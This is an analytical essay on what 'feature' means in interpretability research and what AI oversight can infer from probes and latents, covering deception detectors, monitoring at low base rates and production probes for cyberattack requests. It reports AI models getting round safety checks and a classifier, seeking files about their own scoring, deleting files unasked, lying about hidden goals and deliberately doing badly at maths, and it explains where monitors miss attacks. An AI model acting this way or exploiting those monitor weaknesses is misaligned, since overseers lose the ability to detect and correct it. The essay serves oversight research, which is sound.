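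Critics could object that levels make it too easy to rescue a failed claim. If ablating a rain latent does nothing, researchers can say that the real feature is a subspace, or, if that fails too, a circuit. The principles address this by requiring researchers to specify what they want to explain and to test neighbouring levels. Someone who proposes that a group of latents carries information about rain should predict that ablating the group will change the output, and should check whether ablating one latent is enough. If neither ablation changes the output, the claim has failed at both levels.

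Pluralism of levels helps to explain why latents from different training runs can differ while the subspaces they span stay much the same. It does less to explain why the description and control tests disagree, because researchers can run both on the same latent. Moving to another level may reveal a backup component or a missing group, but responding to rain and causing the model to write about rain are still different properties.

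### Dropping the word

If "feature" has several meanings, researchers could stop using the word. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposes that psychologists do this with the word "concept". They use it to mean the information that people retrieve by default when they think about something. Machery argues that people usually have at least three separate bodies of such information about a thing. For dogs, these include a prototype, which contains the typical properties of dogs, exemplars, which are memories of particular dogs, and a theory, which explains why dogs are the way they are.

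Prototypes best explain the results of some experiments on how people classify things, while exemplars or theories best explain the results of others. One study gave participants pairs of sentences that seem to contradict each other, such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Between 20 and 80 per cent of participants, depending on the pair, agreed with both sentences. A plausible explanation is that they used a theory of tomatoes to judge one sentence and a prototype to judge the other.

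Machery argues that a scientific term should normally pick out a natural kind, a class whose members share many important properties because of some causal mechanism. Scientists should drop a term that doesn't, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the drawbacks, so a word can have several meanings and still be worth keeping. One drawback of keeping "concept" is that psychologists waste effort looking for properties that all concepts share.

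The same argument would apply to "feature" if no mechanism makes the three tests tend to agree. Whether such a mechanism exists is an open question, and the common-cause account depends on it too. Dropping the word wouldn't mean that networks have no detectors or controls. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn’t*, warns against confusing the claim that things don't belong under one label with the claim that they don't exist.

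Several critics accept that there are different kinds of concept but want to keep the word. Weiskopf (2010) argues in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* that the evidence supports pluralism, not elimination. In another reply to Machery, the psychologist Justin Couchman and colleagues compare concepts to a Swiss army knife, because the different kinds all serve the general goal of grouping things usefully. Löhr objects in *Are concepts a natural kind?* that Machery's conclusion depends on defining concepts as stable bodies of information that don't vary with context. Someone could make a similar mistake about features by defining them as directions with one fixed meaning and then concluding from Smith's examples that the word is useless.

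Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, propose a compromise in which a term is dropped only where it causes trouble. The case for dropping it is stronger when it has many theoretical roles and when an argument depends heavily on it. By this standard, "feature" is harmless in "the figure shows four features from layer 8", but not in "the model has a deception feature, so removing it will make the model honest", where it means both something that responds to deception and something that causes it. The gap between the two would be obvious if the sentence began "a latent activates on text about deception".

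Taylor and Vickers give an example in which defining a word and using it carefully did not prevent misunderstanding. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is an inconsistent theory, and he stated what he meant by "theory". Others still objected that the theory is consistent, largely because they understood its content slightly differently.

Novick and Haueis (2021), in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, are more tolerant of words with several meanings. They studied cases in which scientists decided that a concept had become too complicated, and they conclude that this depends on how scientists use the concept as well as on how many meanings it has. They recommend tolerance as the default, which still allows researchers to drop "feature" from particular arguments.

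### Genes and species

Biologists have faced a similar choice with "gene". In classical genetics, a gene was the unit of mutation, function and recombination (the exchange of material between chromosomes). In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer mapped mutations to different places within single genes of a virus. His results suggested that a mutation could affect a single base, the smallest unit of the DNA sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the gene, he proposed "muton" for the unit of mutation, "recon" for the unit of recombination and "cistron" for the unit of function. Only "cistron" caught on, and only to some extent.

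This split helped genetics because Benzer could say how the units were related. A unit of function contains many places where mutations can occur, arranged in a line. Biologists later had to revise the unit of function too. They found that cells in organisms such as animals and plants cut pieces out of the copy of a gene before using it to make a protein, and can join the remaining pieces in different ways. One stretch of DNA can therefore code for several proteins.

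Biologists still use "gene" in several senses. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, distinguish instrumental, nominal and postgenomic genes. *Four conclusions* (2013) describes the instrumental gene as a unit for analysing inheritance and the nominal gene as a clearly defined structure that biologists use to label genomes. The postgenomic gene is a unit of information, and it has become increasingly hard to reconcile with the nominal gene.

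Pluralism can hide a mistake, as another distinction shows. The philosopher Lenny Moss separates genes that predict traits from genes that supply possible amino acid sequences for proteins. A gene variant can predict a disease because it is broken and makes no working protein. It is a gene "for" the disease only in the predictive sense, so treating it as instructions for building the disease misrepresents how the disease arises. Inferring that a latent produces deception because it predicts text about deception is a similar mistake.

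Biologists also define species in more than one way. One definition groups organisms that can interbreed and have fertile offspring, and another groups them by common descent. The interbreeding definition helps explain the evolution of many sexual organisms, but it doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, so biologists can't use it to compare the number of species in a sexual group and an asexual one.

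The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky first argued for eliminating the word "species" from biology. He later changed his mind because the word is well established in teaching, field guides and laws, and he saw no pressing need to drop it if biologists use it carefully. Taylor and Vickers reply that biologists can keep the word in field guides and still replace it in arguments where its definitions lead to different conclusions.

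### What a pluralist has to provide

These precedents suggest that pluralism works when scientists state the scope of each concept, know how the concepts are related, and don't infer one from another without evidence. For a control claim about the rain latent, the scope would include the model, the layer, the kind of prompt and the steering strength. For example, researchers might claim that steering the latent at up to twice its highest normal value makes one model mention rain more often in stories. That claim wouldn't automatically extend to the model's answers to questions about the weather.

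To find out how description and control are related, researchers would have to run both tests on the same latents. Suppose they test 200 latents, with these invented results:

| | Passes the control test | Fails the control test | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the description test | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Fails the description test | 6 | 114 | 5% |

Latents that pass the description test are five times as likely to pass the control test, so a good description is evidence of control and would help researchers decide which latents to try first. But three quarters of the well-described latents still fail the control test, so researchers couldn't skip that test.

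The relation might also change from one part of a network to another. Arad and colleagues found high input scores mainly in early layers and high output scores mainly in late ones, so a table made from one layer might not hold for the next. If researchers can't say where a relation holds, they can avoid some mistakes by using separate names, but they still won't know what to expect.

### Does pluralism collapse into unity?

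Once researchers know how the concepts are related, they might seem to have one concept again. The philosopher David Danks makes a similar argument in a reply to Machery. He shows that prototypes, exemplars and theories can all be special cases of graphical models, which represent relationships as points joined by links. Each concept in the older theories corresponds to a graphical model that leads to the same judgements, so prototypes, exemplars and theories may all be variants of one kind of thing.

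Whether the argument works for features depends on the relation. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit measure one quantity because either number is enough to calculate the other. Voltage and current are also related, by $V = IR$, but they are different quantities because the resistance $R$ can vary.

Description and control are more like voltage and current. A latent's activation depends on the encoder vector $w_i$, while a small steering push of strength $\lambda$ changes the output $F$ by about

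$$\Delta F \approx \lambda\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ depends on the later layers, which the description test doesn't examine. Two networks with identical early layers can therefore have latents with identical activations but different effects on the output. The activation and the effect are two quantities, even though someone who knew all the weights of one network could calculate both and explain them in one theory.

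Pluralists object in turn that unified accounts just choose a favourite test and call whatever passes it a feature. This is partly true of the causal-variable account, since no description score, however high, can make up for having no causal role. But the account isn't equivalent to any single control test. It rejects parasite features, even though they pass an interchange test, and accepts a variable whose removal has no effect because a backup component takes over. It gives priority to causal experiments as a group, and some of these can correct others.

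The objection is weaker against the other unified accounts. Harding's account requires both information and use, and the common-cause account doesn't favour any test.

A unified concept would be more than a convenient label if it improved predictions. Suppose researchers know a latent's scores on all three tests and want to predict how steering with it will affect a new task. The unified concept adds information the scores leave out if the prediction becomes more accurate when researchers also know whether the latent corresponds to a variable in the network's computation. Otherwise, the separate concepts are enough for that purpose.

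## What oversight needs from a claim that a feature is present

People who oversee AI systems can use a latent or a probe without deciding whether "feature" names one thing or several. But they need to know what they are assuming about the latent or probe, which depends on how they use it.

| Use | What has to be true | Test it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a running system | The unit's activation predicts the behaviour in the text the system will process | Description |
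| Auditing a model for unknown goals | The unit leads investigators to something they can confirm in another way | Description, with a dictionary that has a latent for the goal |
| Changing behaviour by steering | Changing the unit changes the behaviour wherever the behaviour matters | Control |
| Giving assurance that something is absent | No part of the model does it, including parts nobody has examined | None of the three is enough |

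### Monitoring when real cases are rare

A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score or a latent's activation passes a threshold. It can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, just as a smoke alarm is useful although smoke doesn't cause fires. But the monitor has to work even though the behaviour it is meant to detect may be very rare.

Take a monitor that catches 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, in a system where 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, 100 are deceptive, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 per cent. If $r$ is the share of real cases the monitor catches, $f$ is its false-alarm rate and $p$ is the share of responses that are real cases, then

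$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Catching the last deceptive response would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. A second monitor with the same error rates could achieve this by checking every alarm, if the two make mistakes independently. It would keep about 98 of the correct alarms and 100 of the false ones.

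Real cases can be this rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that the model sometimes worked around safety checks during internal use, and that monitoring detected this in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses.

The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score for probes, is a poor guide to performance when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an area of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsifying runs, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed the agents' transcripts. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification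 in the text, but not in the internal state of the Gemini models.

Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also change a probe's measured detection rate. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens although the probe classifies a response by its average score. Correcting the error lowered the share caught in a roleplaying test from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

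### A probe in a deployed product

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, but real users also send very long ones, and the ordinary long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how some of their classifiers performed:

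| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails on long attacks because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Using the highest score fixes this but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one in a million chance of scoring high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. The third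 probe is a compromise between the two, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

They chose thresholds using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and the uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide.

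The error rates of these probes depend on the input. The selected probe missed 2.4 per cent of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A description test on short, direct requests would have revealed neither this weakness nor the problem with long prompts.

### Who decides which examples are deceptive

Security experts can label a request for a cyberattack by reading it. Deception is harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, set a higher bar still. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome, and they argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as such. They describe three problems:

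- **Reflexes.** A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be carrying out a trained response, like an opossum playing dead, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.
- **Roleplay.** A common test tells the model that it is a secret service agent with something to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one such prompt with stage directions about its own posture, as if it were writing fiction.
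- **Changed beliefs.** When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this. Its claim to be Qwen may then be an honest mistake.

Labels can be wrong for simpler reasons too. One public dataset counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gets the question right in harmless contexts but wrong when the user mentions a weapon. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key on 34 per cent of the examples labelled as lies. If all of those were honest answers, a perfect lie detector would seem to catch only 66 per cent of lies. The checking model also makes mistakes, so the true share of mislabelled examples is uncertain.

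Researchers can also train a model to lie, but it may then stop representing the truth. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that existing models trained this way hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They trained 13 new models from two versions of Qwen and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One model reasons that the user is female and translates her sentence into French with feminine endings, but denies knowing her gender when she asks.

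The detectors' scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The type of probe used by Goldowsky-Dill and others fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on lies the model was trained to tell. A new probe, applied when the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the labels came from the same reasoning. The first probe's area under the ROC curve fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of its drop in balanced accuracy came from a threshold that didn't carry over to the trained lies.

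Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did better with more data and larger probes. They avoided judging intent by collecting 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a statement that the conversation itself or common knowledge shows to be false. Typically, the model gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says yes. They then tested the probes on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

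A much simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median area of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe, so in this test the activations added little information beyond the model's output probabilities.

They suggest that the maths model may not represent itself as having the goal when the question comes without relevant context. When the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the area rose to 0.93. This kind of explanation could be used to excuse any miss, so it needs separate evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer some evidence from activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

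It is also unclear whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen also detects deception in two other model families, and that probes transfer between languages and between two kinds of prompt. But both kinds of prompt tell the model to deceive, so Smith and colleagues' roleplay problem applies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception after testing Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. However, one of its comparisons picks the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, which favours separate probes.

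### Using latents to find things worth checking

An audit can work with a less accurate detector than an automatic monitor needs, because people check what the detector finds. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors. A detector can help an audit even if it responds to something merely associated with lying, such as general misbehaviour.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it used latents to search transcripts from the model's training:

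1. Researchers found latents for a list of concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, by comparing activations on pairs of contrasting texts.
2. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript and flagged transcripts in the top 1 per cent, relative to a reference set.
3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
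4. People read the most worrying transcripts that remained.

The third step is needed because a latent can fit its label well and still fail to distinguish deceiving someone from reading about deception. The second step also produces many flags by design. With 100 latents whose flags are independent, 63 per cent of ordinary transcripts would receive at least one.

The search found real incidents. In one, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" activated while the model was looking through the file system for files about how its work would be scored. The transcript confirms that the model did this. The accuracy of the latent's label matters less, because the latent had already served its purpose by leading people to the transcript.

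Claims about what the model "knew" depend much more on the label. In another incident, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a workaround. Latents for secrecy and policy violations activated, although the text didn't mention either. A second tool, which turns activations into written descriptions, indicated that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting round a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 makes the stronger claim that the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Such a claim needs evidence that the latent distinguishes awareness of breaking a rule from the presence of a rule in the text.

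An audit for *unknown* goals has the further difficulty that a list of concepts covers only goals somebody thought of. Anthropic added other latents that researchers noticed while reading transcripts, but this works only if the dictionary has a latent for the goal.

### From deceptive text to deceptive behaviour

Steering needs evidence of control, and people can easily mistake a good description for such evidence. For example, someone might argue:

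1. This latent activates on deceptive text.
2. Therefore, suppressing it will stop the model from deceiving people.

The argument is missing the premise that the model can't deceive anyone unless this latent is active. The description test behind the first step can't support that premise, because it doesn't measure what the model needs in order to act.

The missing premise could easily be false. The latent may respond to deception in what the model reads, such as a novel about a con man, and play no part in what it writes. The model may also have other ways to produce the same behaviour. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that distinguishes deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion.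 Removing one direction therefore leaves plenty of information about deception behind, though this doesn't show that the models use them all.

Suppressing the latent could even cause deception, if the model uses it to inhibit misleading answers. Suppose a model misleads the user whenever $g - 2d > 0$, where $g$ is how much a misleading answer would help with the task and $d$ is the activation of a latent for deception. With $g = 1$ and $d = 1$, $g - 2d$ is −1 and the model stays honest. If researchers set $d$ to 0, $g - 2d$ rises to 1 and the model misleads the user.

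Anthropic found something similar in Mythos Preview. Latents for transgressive actions promoted those actions in some contexts and inhibited them in others, apparently by making the transgression more salient, which led to caution or refusal. The effects of steering towards emotions were also hard to predict from the labels. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete, and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely. This seems to be because the first kind of steering reduced deliberation and the second increased it. These experiments used an earlier version of the model in which destructive actions were more common.

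Fixing a latent at zero to suppress deception also disables any monitor that uses that latent, because the latent is then zero whether or not the model is honest. Researchers need another way to check whether deception has stopped, such as comparing the model's statements with records of what it did.

### Why absence is the hardest claim

To show that a model has a hidden goal, researchers need to find one good piece of evidence. To show that it has none, they need all of the following to be true:

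- If the model had the goal, its activations would represent it.
- The probe or dictionary covers every form the representation could take.
- The texts examined include contexts in which the goal would be active.
- The detector would respond to the goal in those contexts.

No test for features establishes all of this. The description and control tests apply to units researchers have already found. The reconstruction test covers the whole activation, but every dictionary leaves part of it unexplained, and that part could include the goal.

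One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models shows how much the third condition matters. They trained it to steer enterprise customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, the model behaved like the original. The probe caught 94 per cent of false denials when an enterprise customer asked about the goal, but only 2 per cent when a free user asked, which was the same as its false-alarm rate.

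Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such a goal, and the probe raises no alarm when the model denies it. In the enterprise setting, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.06}{0.1 \times 0.06 + 0.9 \times 0.98} \approx 0.7\%$$

In the free setting, the 0.06 becomes 0.98 and the chance stays at exactly 10 per cent, so the probe's silence is no evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense believe its denial when it talks to free users. In that case, a *lie* detector is correct not to flag the denial, but an auditor who concludes that the model has no hidden goal is still wrong. A real auditor would also have to guess that they should ask about enterprise customers.

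Claims that a behaviour is absent are slightly easier because they can be limited to a sample. If a monitor that catches a share $r$ of cases finds none in $n$ random responses, the true rate is below about $3/(rn)$, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 responses, this limit is 0.03 per cent if the monitor catches every case and 0.16 per cent if it catches 18.9 per cent. The limit applies only to responses like those in the sample.

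Cooney and colleagues call high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs "the strong hope", and conclude that current detectors are far from achieving it. To estimate how often a detector misses lies, researchers need known lies, which some other method must already have detected. Lies that no method can detect never enter the test, so the estimate of $r$ will probably be too high.

Developers can still report carefully what they looked for and didn't find. In the September card, Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of long-horizon strategic deception, which limits the claim to what the monitoring found. Interpretability results need the same care. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, reports that activations alone suggested the model was aware of being tested in 6.5 per cent of its turns, while 83 per cent showed no sign of this.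 The 83 per cent includes any turns where the method missed such awareness.

### Validity for a use and claims about causes

Two views about standards of evidence lead to different advice. On the psychometrician Michael Kane's view, which ties validity to a particular use of a score, researchers set out every step from the score to the decision and look for evidence on the weakest steps. For the Gemini probes, the steps would be roughly these:

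- **Scoring:** the score reflects how harmful the prompt is.
- **Generalisation:** new prompts of the same kind would give similar results.
- **Extrapolation:** the results carry over from test prompts to real traffic.
- **Decision:** acting on the alarms does more good than harm.

The linear probe fails at extrapolation, because it misses nearly all long attacks. Whether the model itself uses the direction doesn't come into it.

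The other view is that such success is fragile unless researchers know what causes it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go with refusal? | Probes, descriptions of latents, reconstruction |
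| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Steering, ablation, patching |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request if they had been different? | An intervention on that request, plus a model of what stays fixed |

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs like "encodes".

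Success on a test task is informative about the real task only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. This is a problem for researchers who would judge interpretability purely by success on practical tasks. For example, if lying models in the test data nearly always apologise, a probe for apologies will do well at detecting lies. It will stop working when a new model lies without apologising, and nobody could have predicted this from the test score alone.

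Some claims survive a change of conditions without causal evidence, so the strong version of this view, that only causal claims do, goes too far. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes carried over from ordinary falsehoods to most of the hidden goals, with no evidence about causes. Causal evidence can also fail to carry over. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention that changes refusal on some prompts may not work against new jailbreaks.

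Kane's approach is therefore the better starting point, since different decisions need different evidence, but it still raises questions about causes. Deciding to suppress a latent requires evidence from interventions. Extrapolating to new conditions requires either test data from those conditions or a reason to think that whatever made the detector work will still be there. A company that keeps labelling fresh samples of its own traffic can rely mostly on test data, while an auditor worried about a situation that hasn't happened yet needs a reason to expect the detector to keep working. For some of the most serious situations, neither may be available. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are enough for failures that behavioural tests miss.

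### What a report of a feature should state

A report should describe what the unit does before giving it a name, with enough detail for readers to judge whether the evidence supports their own use. An invented example shows what this could look like:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One latent of an SAE with 65,000 latents, at layer 20 of one version of a model |
| Claim | It activates when the model misreports the result of a software test |
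| Intended use | Choosing transcripts for people to read |
| Labels | Two reviewers compared the model's statements with the test logs and disagreed on 4 per cent |
| Description | It catches 70 per cent of cases and flags 0.1 per cent of other responses. With 1 real case in 10,000, about 1 alarm in 15 is right |
| Reconstruction | A similar latent appears in 8 of 10 training runs, and the SAE leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained |
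| Control | Ablating it lowers the rate of misreporting from 5 to 4 per cent, and so does ablating random latents that are active equally often |
| Conditions tested | Coding tasks in English, up to 50,000 tokens, with the default system prompt |
| Uses not supported | Suppressing the latent to prevent misreporting, or treating its silence as proof of honesty |

This latent would be useful for its stated purpose even though it failed the control test. If the developer trains the model further, researchers should repeat the measurements, because the latent may then respond to something else.
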